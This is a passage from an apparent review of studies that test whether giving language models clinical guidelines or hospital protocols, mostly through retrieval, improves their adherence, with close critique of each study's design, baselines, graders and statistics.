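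The researchers did not count harmful answers separately. Their "wrong" category combines potentially dangerous advice with answers that were incorrect, very incomplete or beside the point, so the share of dangerous answers was probably no more than 12% for GPT-4o alone and 4% with the guidelines. In one of the remaining failures, the model used the right guideline but left out that the recommended treatment is off-label. In another, it replied that no further input was needed because the retrieved guideline looked good.

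With the guidelines, GPT-4o answered 92% of the knowledge questions correctly but only 82% of the cases. This gap alone doesn't show that the guidelines helped less on cases, because GPT-4o could have been ten points worse on cases without them. However, Masanneck and colleagues report that the gap was smaller for the unaided models, except Mixtral, which did better on cases (31% against 19%). GPT-4o's two unaided scores must average 60%. If they were equal, the guidelines added about 32 points on knowledge questions and 22 on cases. If the unaided model was five points worse on cases, the gains were about 29 and 24.

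So the gain was smaller on cases, though the data are not enough to determine its exact size. The share of errors removed was also smaller on cases, at 55% to 60%, compared with about 80% on knowledge questions. The paper tests the gap between question types separately for each system, but not whether the gain differs between question types.

Masanneck and colleagues think the search fails more often on cases because a case description shares fewer words with the guideline than a direct question does. They did not measure retrieval recall, and the scores would be the same if the model found the right passage but misapplied it to the patient. The hepatitis C experiment by Kresevic and colleagues gives their explanation weak support. It involved no search, and the clinical scenarios gained more points than the plain text questions, but there were only five scenarios.

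A study from a related field gives better evidence that searches fail. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) used 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on stroke and one on narrowed carotid arteries. GPT-4o mini answered 20.0% correctly without retrieval and 57.6% with five retrieved chunks, and its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. Three other models, tested only with retrieval, answered between 56.6% and 70.6% correctly. With retrieval, the four models gave 50 wrong answers, and one of the researchers looked for the cause of each. In 40, the search had not supplied the relevant information. For example, it mixed up passages on surgery to clear the artery with passages on stents, or returned tables that had become unreadable when converted to text. Only eight came from faulty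 reasoning about adequate text, such as misreading an age threshold for an operation.

In a separate test with 384 generated questions, Vach and colleagues' search method put the right chunk among its top five results 74.7% of the time. If it did equally well on the 85 real questions and failed searches did no harm, GPT-4o mini would have answered about 70% of questions correctly when the search succeeded, compared with 57.6% overall. A keyword search found the right chunk slightly more often (82.0%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

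In both studies, the collection held only the guidelines the questions were about. A hospital's collection would hold many more, so the search would probably fail more often.

### The same model with and without the guideline

Several specialty studies compare a model that has a guideline with a different model that lacks one. An oral cancer study shows how misleading this comparison can be, because its researchers ran it first and then ran a better one.

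In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions about the German guideline for oral cancer. In the first round, six systems answered each question three times, and three surgeons scored the 900 answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. A version of GPT-5 with the guideline uploaded averaged 3.80, while four open models without it averaged between 2.54 and 2.86, so the guideline appeared to raise scores by about a point.

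Part of that difference may come from GPT-5 itself, which was not tested without an outside source in this round. The sixth system also ran on GPT-5 but searched the research literature instead of the guideline. It scored 3.50, not significantly lower than 3.80.

The surgeons could also tell which answers came from a model with the guideline. When the researchers later removed all citations from a set of answers, the reviewers guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. When the reviewers re-scored the answers of the GPT-5 system with the guideline, its average score rose from 3.80 to 4.78. The system had not changed, which suggests that the scores depended heavily on the reviewers' expectations and on the scoring round.

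The second experiment provides stronger evidence because it compared each model with itself. Four open models and GPT-5 answered the same 50 questions with and without five short passages retrieved from the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer had no models among those tested, scored the answers without being told which model or condition had produced them.

| Model | Unaided score | With guideline | Gain | Answers with false content, unaided | Answers with false content, with guideline |
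|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 | 28% | 4% |

The average gain was 0.64 points (95% interval 0.47 to 0.80), though the individual gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant. The guideline narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest model scores from 0.78 points to 0.14. Strong models have less room to improve on a five-point scale, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the narrowing, since Mistral gained 59% of the points it had been missing and GPT-5 only 37%.

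This grader is not fully independent either. The researchers validated it against the same surgeons who could recognize the guideline answers, so its scores may reflect their expectations. It did not simply reward length, because answers with the guideline were much shorter (264 words on average, compared with 484), and a gain of 0.48 remained after adjusting for length. Vollmer and colleagues place most weight on figures computed directly from the search logs, such as the rise in traceable citations from 0% to between 51% and 89%. Those figures are objective, but they are weak evidence of adherence. Some rise was certain because a model cannot cite passages it has not received.

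Retrieval recall was 92% in the logs, and DeepSeek scored 4.96 in an oracle condition, where it was given the right section directly. If every successful search had worked as well as the oracle and every failed one had left the score unchanged, DeepSeek would have averaged 4.89 with retrieval, but it averaged 4.44. Failed searches alone cannot explain this difference, because the average would still have been about 4.64 if all of those answers had received the minimum score of 1. DeepSeek must therefore have given worse answers than in the oracle condition even when the search found the right reference. The retrieved passages were only about 400 tokens long, so they may have contained only part of the section that the oracle supplied, and the other passages may have distracted the model.

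The researchers then tested the models on 25 more questions drawn from the same guideline's recommendations. The average gain was 1.11 points, and the tendency of weaker models to gain more mostly disappeared. All four open models gained between 1.20 and 1.24, including DeepSeek, which had gained only 0.36 on the first set. GPT-5 gained 0.64, and this time its gain was significant. How much a strong model benefits therefore depends heavily on the questions.

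Other studies mostly found that weaker models gain more. In a test on rheumatology cases, *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance* reports that small models benefited most consistently, while larger ones started higher and gained less. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), which used public medical benchmarks and published cases, found no improvement in its two best models. The weakest Gemini model is a partial exception, since it gained less than the strongest from full monographs but slightly more when given the right excerpt. Weak models may benefit most when the text is short enough for them to use, as it was in the oral cancer test.

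The method of retrieval also matters. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested four models already trained on medical text. An ordinary online search left their average accuracy at 67%, while a system that searched and reasoned in several steps raised it to 75%. The questions were diagnostic, so the result bears more on retrieval in general than on adherence to guidelines.

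### Questions that need more of the guideline

Vollmer and colleagues also rated each of their 50 questions as easy, medium or hard, based on its clinical complexity and how many guideline sections a full answer needs. These ratings do not depend on which questions the models got wrong, so they avoid regression to the mean. They report scores by difficulty only for the first round, which had the problems described above. The last two columns are calculated from their published scores.

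| Difficulty | Questions | GPT-5 with the guideline | Average of four unaided open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 4.46 | 2.67 | 1.79 |
| Medium | 23 | 3.74 | 2.64 | 1.10 |
| Hard | 18 | 3.54 | 2.69 | 0.85 |

The system with the guideline outperformed the unaided models by less than half as much on hard questions as on easy ones. The unaided models, answering from memory, did about equally badly at every difficulty level, so the hard questions were harder only for the system that had to find and combine several parts of the guideline.

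The differences between GPT-5 and the open models, and the reviewers' expectations, could have inflated the advantage at all three levels, but it is less obvious why either would make it shrink as the questions got harder. The shrinking advantage is consistent with the neurology result, where the gain was smaller on patient cases. With nine easy questions, though, the pattern is only suggestive, and breaking down the paired experiment by difficulty would be a much better test.

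### High scores without a baseline

*Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models* (2025), a study of prostate cancer screening with the PSA blood test, reports one of the highest adherence figures in this literature, but it cannot show that retrieval improved adherence. Urologists in Singapore wrote 44 fictional outpatient scenarios, and a system with the European and American guidelines gave concordant advice in 95.5% of 220 answers. Five junior clinicians scored 62.3% from memory and 74.1% when they could consult any source.

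The researchers didn't test the same model without the guidelines, so nobody knows how much of the 95.5% it would have achieved unaided. Before retrieval, the software estimated the patient's life expectancy from age and other illnesses, and it ruled out screening for patients who were over 72 or unlikely to live ten more years. These rules could have settled some scenarios without the model reading the guidelines. The researchers also accepted an answer that matched either guideline, and the system gave both recommendations where the two differed, so it may have had two chances to be right.

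The 220 answers come from five runs on each of 44 scenarios. The system was either right in all five runs or wrong in all five, so the evidence is closer to 44 results than 220, and 42 of the 44 were correct. In one of the two failures, the age rule excluded a 72-year-old with strong risk factors. In the other, a 55-year-old had a PSA of 2.8, and the search returned everything the model needed. One sentence in the European guideline gave 3.0 as the usual threshold, and another in the same passage advised repeating the test after a "moderately elevated" result. The model didn't connect the two, so it treated 2.8 as moderately elevated and recommended an unnecessary test. A system can therefore fail even when its search finds all the relevant text.

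In the study, access to sources raised the doctors' adherence by 11.8 points, removing about 31% of their errors. They always answered from memory first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the scenarios twice. They took 28 seconds per answer with sources, compared with 23 from memory, and cannot have read much of the 239-page European guideline in the extra five seconds.

A review of dementia studies is weaker evidence against retrieval than its abstract implies. In *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 11 studies and concluded that retrieval improved usability but not accuracy. Only one of the studies used retrieval. In that study, 20 caregivers gave a GPT-4 chatbot with retrieval a usability score of 83.8, compared with 72.5 for ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, but the difference may come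 from GPT-4 rather than retrieval. The review's results include no accuracy score for either chatbot, so it leaves open whether retrieval makes advice on dementia more accurate. The finding that accuracy did not improve comes from a different study, which changed only the wording of the prompt.

### When the patient's record is the obstacle

Most of these tests describe the patient in a few tidy sentences, but Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues at a heart center in Berlin used the documents that doctors work from. For *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice Guideline–Concordant Treatment* (2025), they collected the records of 80 patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Surgeons can replace the valve in open surgery, or doctors can insert a new one through a catheter. The European guideline bases the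 choice on age, surgical risk, other illnesses and anatomy. A team of specialists at the hospital had chosen surgery for 24 patients and a catheter for 56.

Nine language models made the same choice ten times for each patient, under four conditions. They received either the original reports (discharge letters, scans and heart examinations) or a short summary that the study team wrote by hand, each with and without a summary of the relevant guideline content. The researchers supplied the guideline text directly, so the models did not depend on a search to find it.

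They measured agreement with the specialists using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Accuracy would be misleading because a model that always chose the catheter would agree with the specialists on 70% of patients but have a kappa of 0.

With the original patient reports, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached a kappa of 0.22. Adding the guideline raised it to 0.40 but changed little for the other models. Replacing the reports with summaries improved most models substantially, even without the guideline. The models did best with both, reaching a kappa of up to 0.63. The guideline therefore made little difference for most models unless they also received the summaries. The abstract reports the two changes together, which could make the guideline's contribution seem larger than it was.

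For example, Google's PaLM 2 received the guideline and the original reports on a 56-year-old man at very low surgical risk. It recommended a catheter because, according to its answer, he was severely frail and had had heart surgery before. The rule it applied was in the guideline, but both claims about the patient were false.

This difficulty differs from an unknown rule, a vague presentation or a branching guideline because the model has the right guideline but lacks a reliable account of the patient to apply it to. The study is limited by its use of German reports and older models. It also used the specialists' decisions as its standard instead of the guideline itself, although the researchers checked those decisions and found no substantial departures from it. Newer models handle long records better, so the result may not hold for them. Even so, a gain measured on tidy summaries may overstate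 what the same guideline would add in a hospital where nobody prepares them. Where somebody does, a language model may not be necessary, since a simple program that followed the guideline's flowchart did about as well as the best models.

### How adherence differs between specialties without retrieval

A fair comparison of specialties needs the same models, case-writing method and grader throughout. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* meets these conditions, but it tests the models without giving them guidelines. Its benchmark, CPGBench, contains 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines across 24 specialties. For each recommendation, a model wrote a conversation in which a doctor applies it to a patient.

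The benchmark uses each conversation twice. In the recognition test, the tested model reads the whole conversation and lists any guideline recommendations in it. In the adherence test, the conversation stops just before the doctor applies the recommendation, and the tested model writes the next reply without being told that a guideline applies. GPT-4o then judges whether the reply contains the recommendation.

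Across eight models, recognition ranged from 71.1% to 89.6% and adherence from 21.8% to 63.2%. The recognition test doesn't really measure knowledge of guidelines, because the recommendation is already in the text. This weakens the researchers' interpretation of the gap as one between knowing guidelines and applying them. Recognition is also a very poor predictor of adherence. GPT-5 and the small model Llama 3 8B recognized nearly the same share of recommendations (79.5% and 79.4%), but GPT-5 followed 63.2% and Llama 21.8%.

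Recognition varied little by specialty, with standard deviations of about three to six percentage points, calculated from the published variances. Adherence varied significantly by specialty for every model. It was highest in preventive medicine and relatively high in family medicine, pediatrics, and allergy and immunology. It was low in anesthesiology, dermatology, radiology and thoracic surgery, and no model reached 55% in radiology or thoracic surgery. The models ranked in largely the same order in every specialty, so a hospital department gains little by looking for a model that suits its field.

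The differences between specialties may partly reflect how specific their recommendations are, because general advice is easy to match by chance. For example, GPT-4o received credit for mentioning immunotherapy when the recommendation was for one particular drug against a cancer of the eye. A language model also assigned each guideline to a specialty, and nobody checked the assignments. Some specialties are small, and nuclear medicine has only about 100 recommendations.

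The benchmark also identifies 6,632 recommendations where an omission or delay could cause severe harm within hours or days. Every model recognized a larger share of these but followed a smaller share, by 1.3 to 5.1 points. Guideline text would be most valuable here if it closed the gap between recognizing and following recommendations, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it does.

Low scores without guidelines in radiology or thoracic surgery leave more room for improvement but, as with the Gemini models, don't guarantee it. A specialty's scores could be low because its recommendations are hard to apply, in which case the guideline text might help less than the low scores suggest.

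### Why gains from separate studies cannot be ranked by specialty

Comparing the published gains does not reliably show whether guidelines help more in one specialty than in another, even though three of the studies report the share of correct answers.

| Study | Guidelines | Model | Unaided | With guideline | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kresevic and colleagues | Hepatitis C | GPT-4 Turbo | 43% | 67% | 24 | 42% |
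| Masanneck and colleagues | Neurology, US | GPT-4o | 60% | 87% | 26 | 66% |
| Vach and colleagues | Stroke and carotid disease, Germany | GPT-4o mini | 20% | 58% | 38 | 47% |

The German stroke and carotid guidelines rank first by points gained, but the US neurology guidelines rank first by share of errors removed. The ranking also depends on which models were tested. GPT-4o mini scored 40% unaided on the US questions but 20% on the German ones, even though both teams worked at the same university hospital in Düsseldorf and used nearly identical three-grade scales. Because one model's baseline differed by 20 points within one broad field, a similar difference between two specialties is very weak evidence about the specialties themselves.

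The oral cancer study shows how much the gain can vary within one specialty. On one set of questions, the gain ranged from 0.30 to 0.94 points depending on the model. DeepSeek's gain rose from 0.36 to 1.24 on another set of questions from the same guideline. A second guideline, on a jaw disease that certain bone drugs can cause, produced an average gain of 1.07 points, compared with 0.64 on the first set of cancer questions and 1.11 on the second. Someone who saw only the results for the first set and the jaw guideline might conclude that retrieval helps more with jaw disease than with cancer.

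Some scales can't be compared with the others because their scores don't convert into percentage points of adherence. *Development and Evaluation of an Augmented Artificial Intelligence Model for Urogynecology Queries* scored patient information on a scale that includes a mark for citing sources. Retrieval raised the median total from 16 to 22, but from 14.5 to 18 when the researchers left that mark out, so a large part of the improvement came from citations.

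A fair comparison across specialties would test the same models on cases from each, with and without the matching guideline, using the same search and grader throughout. None of the studies described here reports such a comparison. Bergamaschi and colleagues came closest, but their main results divide the cases by stage of care. Grouping those cases by specialty would provide the comparison without any new runs. CPGBench already has labels for 24 specialties, but it would need an extra condition in which the model receives the guideline behind each recommendation.

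## Hospitals' own protocols

The tests so far all use published guidelines, or a reference work's summaries of them, which may have been in the models' training data. Hospitals mostly keep their own protocols on internal networks, although some publish them. University College London Hospital (UCLH) treats its documents as confidential, and the university hospital in Dresden does not release its procedures. A model that gives the right local answer without seeing the protocol has usually inferred it from national guidance or guessed.

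A hospital's protocol can differ from national guidance on which drugs to use. For example, a hospital may recommend a particular first antibiotic for urinary infections because of the bacteria that circulate locally, as Ive, Jozsa and colleagues explain in *Clean & Clear* (2025). The protocol may also set a different threshold for how ill a patient must be before a doctor, rather than a nurse, has to do an assessment. Protocols also list whom to call, which a national guideline cannot do.

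Models can be poor at identifying even national guidelines. *GP or ChatGPT?* tested six chatbots on 24 descriptions of patients with infections, set in Ireland, the UK, the US and Norway. The chatbots referenced the Norwegian guideline correctly in at most 13% of cases. But across the four countries they chose the right antibiotic 59% to 100% of the time, so a model can often follow a guideline without being able to cite it.

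The gain from a hospital protocol should therefore depend heavily on the share of test questions with a purely local answer. Suppose the protocol raises adherence from 10% to 90% on those questions and changes nothing on the rest, where national guidance gives the same answer. The overall gain is then 8 points if a tenth of the questions are local and 40 points if half are.

The gain may also depend on how the model has to use the protocol. When a doctor asks which blood tests acute kidney injury requires, the model only has to find and quote the right passage. When a doctor supplies a patient's notes and asks whether an operation should go ahead, the model has to work out which of the protocol's rules fit that patient. A model can be good at finding rules and bad at applying them. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* similarly found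 that recognizing guidelines was a poor predictor of following them.

### With and without a Singapore hospital's protocols

No published study seems to test one model with and without a hospital's own protocols and break down the gain by specialty and case difficulty. Hospitals are already connecting models to their own documents without that evidence. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant at a European university hospital that draws on internal documents, among other sources. The assistant reached 1,028 users in five months, but the paper mainly reports how much clinicians used it, not whether its advice matched the documents.

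The closest study covers only anesthesia and tests whether models can apply guidelines rather than quote them. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation for 10 Large Language Models and its Generalizability*, Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the anonymized notes of 14 patients from a preoperative clinic. Each model worked without guidelines, with 35 protocols from a large Singapore hospital, or with 23 international guidelines. The main question was whether the patient was fit for surgery or needed further treatment first. Two anesthesiologists used established guidelines to determine the correct answers.

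GPT-4 was right about fitness for the same share of patients, 92.9% (13 of 14), unaided and with the local protocols. In the paper's headline result, GPT-4 scored 96.4% with the international guidelines, compared with 86.6% for eight doctors. That score cannot come from a single run on 14 patients. The international version first scored 93%, the same as the other two versions, and the researchers then ran it four more times because it looked best. The difference between 96.4% and 92.9% is therefore not evidence that the guidelines helped.

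These cases also left little room for improvement. The doctors missed 62.5% of one group of patients (the paper calls these errors false negatives) but got only 13.4% of all their answers wrong, so that group can have included at most three of the 14 patients. A system that gave every patient the same answer could therefore have scored 79% or more.

The models also had to decide whether a nurse or a doctor should see the patient, and the rule for this is local. In Singapore, a nurse may assess adults over 21 who are healthy or only mildly ill, have no abnormal test results, and face neither high-risk surgery nor a high risk of complications. Other countries set looser limits. GPT-4 scored 86% without the local protocols and 93% with them. The gain is in the expected direction, but it amounts to one patient out of 14. GPT-4 probably did well without the protocols because the sickest patients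 need a doctor under any hospital's rule.

In one case, the local protocols helped GPT-4 tell the doctor where to refer the patient. She was 38 and due for sinus surgery, with severe sleep apnea and poorly controlled diabetes. The answer key called for a delay and a referral to the hospital's Internal Medicine Perioperative Team. With the international guidelines, GPT-4 recommended a delay and suggested that she might need an endocrinologist. With the local protocols, it named the team. Both answers earn the same mark for fitness, because that score doesn't cover referrals.

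Supplying protocols made the weakest model, Llama 2 7B, worse. Ke and colleagues found that the share of its responses with critical errors, such as a wrong dose or wrong fasting instructions, rose from 12.8% unaided to 48.6% with one collection and 32.9% with the other. The model could process only about 4,000 tokens, so the researchers gave it ten retrieved passages instead of 30. Current models can process far more text, so this particular failure may no longer occur.

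The study's only measure of difficulty is the ASA class, which anesthesiologists use to grade how ill a patient is. GPT-4 was the most accurate model on the sicker patients (class 3), while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 2 13B were right less than half the time. These figures give each model's accuracy but not how much the protocols improved it, so they do not show whether the protocols helped more with sicker patients.

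A study at a Dresden hospital varied the difficulty of its questions but did not test the model without the hospital's procedures. Muti, Löffler and colleagues (2024), in *Customizing GPT-4 for clinical information retrieval from standard operating procedures*, gave GPT-4 ten procedures and wrote three questions about each. One was broad, one included a single detail about a patient, and one included several. The broad questions test whether the model can find and quote a procedure, while those with several details come closer to testing whether it can apply one. Raters judged the largest share of answers sufficient for clinical use when the question included a single detail, so quality did not fall steadily as the questions became more specific.

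The ratings in Dresden also differed by rater. A medical student judged 57% of answers correct and 67% sufficient for use, while senior physicians judged 56% correct and 50% sufficient. Each rater put the questions to the model separately, so they were not scoring identical answers. Still, the student accepted some answers without considering them fully correct, which is worrying because inexperienced staff are likely to rely on such a tool the most.

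### Selecting lines by number

Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, tried to prevent invented content by not letting the model write the answer. They converted each guideline to plain text and corrected it by hand. For each question, the model chooses one guideline from a list of topics. It then receives the guideline's full text with every line numbered, and returns only the numbers of the relevant lines. Ordinary software copies those lines and shows them to the doctor.

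The result contains only sentences from the guideline, but they can be the wrong ones, as a worked example in the group's 2025 paper shows. The question is how to define a hypertensive emergency, which is very high blood pressure with organ damage. The definition is on line 0, but the printed answer is line 1, which defines hypertensive urgency, very high blood pressure without organ damage. This may be only an error in the paper, but a system that made the same error would give the doctor the wrong definition in the hospital's own words.

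The 2026 study tests the ability to find and quote guideline passages. It uses 96 questions about short UCLH guidelines for acute care, 50 about longer cancer guidelines from Somerset NHS Foundation Trust, and 500 about national NICE guidelines. The hospital questions are brief, such as what dose of a drug to give or when to call intensive care. The NICE questions describe a patient first, but the correct answer is still a passage from the guideline.

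Three clinicians from the research team rated the answers that the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave to the UCLH questions. They compared line selection with a prompt that asked for the smallest safe set of sentences, copied word for word.

| Rating | Line numbers | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
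| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The smallest safe set left out important content surprisingly often for a method designed around safety. For pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, it gave the core treatment but omitted the stomach-protecting drug and the cardiology follow-up, both of which line selection included.

The absence of major omissions is limited evidence that the answers were complete. The clinicians rated four of the 96 line-selection answers irrelevant to the question but recorded no major omissions in them, although an irrelevant answer presumably leaves out what the doctor needed. If the true rate of major omissions were 3%, a sample of 96 would contain none about one time in twenty. All three raters assessed only 12 questions in common, and they all agreed on completeness for six of them.

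The prompts may explain much of the difference between the two methods. The paper describes line selection as finding the minimal set of lines, but its printed prompt instructs the model to select the maximum number of relevant lines and to include a line when unsure. The other method's prompt instructs the model to select the smallest set. An instruction to include more will reduce omissions and increase additions, whether or not the lines are numbered. A fair comparison would use the same instruction for both methods.

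For the other documents and models, Ive and colleagues compared the words in each output with those in a reference answer. The table shows the average share of reference words missing from the output, a rough measure of omissions, then the share of output words absent from the reference, a rough measure of added content. Both are calculated from the published recall and precision. "Copying" means the model reproduced the relevant sentences itself. In "draft first", the model writes an answer from memory, and a second step picks guideline sentences that support, correct or extend it.

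| Documents (average length) | Model | Copying | Line numbers | Draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLH (746 words) | GPT-OSS-120B | 17% / 21% | 6% / 46% | 13% / 58% |
| UCLH | Qwen 32B | 19% / 18% | 10% / 37% | 17% / 56% |
| Somerset (3,153 words) | GPT-OSS-120B | 47% / 58% | 43% / 77% | 36% / 88% |
| NICE (5,224 words) | DeepSeek-V3 | 14% / 36% | 11% / 72% | 10% / 75% |
| NICE | GPT-5 mini | 11% / 41% | 6% / 85% | 8% / 77% |
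| NICE | Qwen3-235B | 18% / 35% | 15% / 71% | 9% / 58% |

Line selection missed less than copying in every row but added more extra text. The extra text was modest on the short UCLH guidelines, where the average answer was 109 words with GPT-OSS-120B. On the NICE guidelines, GPT-5 mini selected 441 words on average for reference answers of 28 words, so a doctor would have to search the selected text for the relevant part.

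On longer documents, drafting first often missed the fewest words. Ive and colleagues suggest that a draft helps guide the model's search through a long text. GPT-5 mini, however, missed slightly fewer words with line numbers, by selecting more than twice as much text.

The rows don't isolate the effect of length, because the reference answers differ too. For UCLH, the researchers built the answers from whole guideline lines, the same units that line selection returns. Clinicians wrote the Somerset answers in their own words, which lowers the overlap for every method. For NICE, GPT-4o mini wrote each question from one paragraph, so a relevant line from elsewhere in the guideline counts as added content. A separate run gives better evidence about length. The researchers cut each NICE guideline to about 800 words from sections likely to be relevant and asked the same questions. Line selection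 then missed less than the other methods with every model. Bergamaschi and colleagues similarly found that excerpts work better than full monographs.

The paper presents line selection as an alternative to letting a model rewrite the guideline, but no condition tested rewriting. Every method in the table returns text from the guideline, so the study cannot show how many errors rewriting would have caused or how much easier a rewritten answer would be to use.

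### The ward chatbot that came first

The same group had tested line selection in 2025 with seven doctors, six UCLH guidelines and the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The doctors rated about 73% of the answers "very relevant", a figure that appears to combine two sets of ratings. On questions the researchers had fixed in advance, 84.6% of 39 ratings were "very relevant". When the doctors read a patient scenario and asked their own questions, 43.8% of 16 ratings were "very relevant" and another 50% were "relevant".

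The doctors' own questions are closer to real use, and also harder, because they may be vague or worded differently from the guideline. But the chatbot only had to find lines in the guideline, and the doctor had to apply them to the patient, so even the scenario questions do not measure adherence.

This earlier prompt did ask for the minimum number of lines. On the fixed questions, the chatbot found every line in the answer key, but only 43% of the lines it returned were in the key. The 2026 prompt is therefore not the only cause of selecting too many lines, though a model this small may follow such an instruction poorly. Even with the extra reading, doctors got three answers from the chatbot in 34 seconds, compared with about 90 seconds on the hospital's network.

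### A few passages or the whole document

Line selection supplies a whole guideline once the model has chosen one, so a wrong choice is a serious error. Morales, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*, tested this kind of search on the antibiotic guide of a São Paulo hospital. Their system retrieved the right protocol in only 83% of cases, even though the guide covers just a handful of infections and the patients were simulated. Like the London studies, this one mainly tested retrieval.

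Once a system has the right document, it can give the model all of it or only a few passages. *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion* (Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a pilot with GPT-5.2, using 52 questions about one Canadian guideline on concussion in children. The same choice applies to hospital protocols, although this guideline is not one. The model had to answer each question and list the recommendations it relied on.

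| Text supplied | Recall | Precision | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole guideline | 100% | 100% | 45 seconds |
| Three passages | 36% | 100% | 25 seconds |
| Five passages | 47% | 79% | 25 seconds |

Recall here is the share of the recommendations in a reference list that the model cited, averaged over the questions. It does not measure whether retrieval found the right guideline, because there was only one, or whether anyone's treatment was correct. Precision is the share of the cited recommendations that were on the list.

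The low recall may reflect the small number of passages retrieved rather than a bad search. Each passage held one recommendation, and with three passages, every recommendation the model cited was on the list. The figures make sense if a typical question called for about eight recommendations and the model cited everything it received. Three passages would then give three out of eight, close to 36%, and five passages, of which about four were relevant, would give four out of eight, close to 47%. Under those assumptions, even a perfect search limited to five passages would reach only about 60%. Retrieving ten or fifteen passages might have removed most of the problem, but the researchers did not try it.

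In the pilot, there was no sign that the longer text overloaded the model. Given the whole guideline, GPT-5.2 listed exactly the reference recommendations for all 52 questions. The only drawback was that it took 20 seconds longer.

That result may be inflated, because Issaoui and colleagues reconstructed the lists from answers given by an earlier version of their chatbot instead of using an independently written answer key. Clinicians had marked recommendations in those answers as missing or wrongly included. If a reviewer overlooked a missing recommendation, it stayed off the list, and a new system that also omitted it was not penalized. The researchers acknowledge that the lists may partly reflect the old answers.

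The difference in tasks may also explain why supplying the whole document worked so well here but not with the Gemini models. GPT-5.2 had to identify every recommendation relevant to a question, so including more of the guideline could only add candidates, whereas the Gemini models had to write a plan for one patient. A hospital that wants its protocols quoted completely therefore has some reason to supply them whole, especially when they are as short as UCLH's, but this doesn't show that the same set-up would be best for applying them.

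## Guidelines that branch: staging, referral and treatment plans

When a recommendation depends on several facts about the patient, a model with the right guideline still has to establish each fact and take the matching branch. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, tested only the choice of branch. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the relevant guideline passages and complete descriptions of 100 patients, then changed one finding in each. The model chose the right action for 66 of the original patients, but for only 49 when the change should have altered the recommendation. It got both versions right for 35 patients, so it failed on nearly half of the 66 after the change. Another model wrote the cases and the answer key, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the key.

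Larger models have the same difficulty. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the full text of the guideline that applied to each of 7,458 cases. The best final-decision accuracy was 75.8% when the case description contained every necessary fact, and 45.4% when the model had to ask for the facts one question at a time. Because the models already had the right guideline, most of the errors must come from gathering facts or applying the guideline. The Gemini models made a similar mistake when they sometimes applied the wrong subgroup's rule with the right monograph in the prompt. The study did not test the models without the guideline, so it cannot show whether having it improved their accuracy.

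### One patient through a decision tree

A real case in a paper on lung cancer shows how much one wrong step can matter. A surgeon has removed a patient's 1.8 cm tumor. One of the two lymph nodes examined near the lung contains cancer, and the tumor has a mutation in the EGFR gene that the drug osimertinib targets. Doctors describe how far a cancer has spread with three codes: T for the tumor's size and local growth, N for lymph nodes and M for distant spread. This patient's cancer is T1b N1 M0.

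Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, use a short decision tree to sort such patients into nine treatment scenarios. A slightly simplified version follows.

1. If the cancer has spread to distant organs, the scenario depends on whether it has a targetable mutation, whether it has progressed after earlier treatment, and how many deposits there are.
2. If it has not spread and a surgeon has already removed it, the patient needs treatment to prevent a relapse.
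3. If it is still in place, the N and T codes determine whether it is inoperable, possibly operable or operable.

The treating clinician put the patient in the second group and prescribed osimertinib for at least three years. The table shows where the tree would lead after a single misreading.

| Misreading | Scenario | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | After surgery | Osimertinib for at least three years |
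| Overlooks the operation | Operable tumor | A plan to remove a tumor that is already gone |
| Takes a harmless spot for distant spread | Advanced cancer with a targetable mutation | Treatment for metastatic disease |
| Overlooks the mutation | After surgery | No reason to give osimertinib |
| Overlooks the positive lymph node | After surgery | Wrong stage, but possibly the right drug |

One of the systems that Lu and colleagues tested overlooked the lymph node but still recommended osimertinib. Errors at the top of the decision tree tend to do more damage because they lead to a different part of the guideline.

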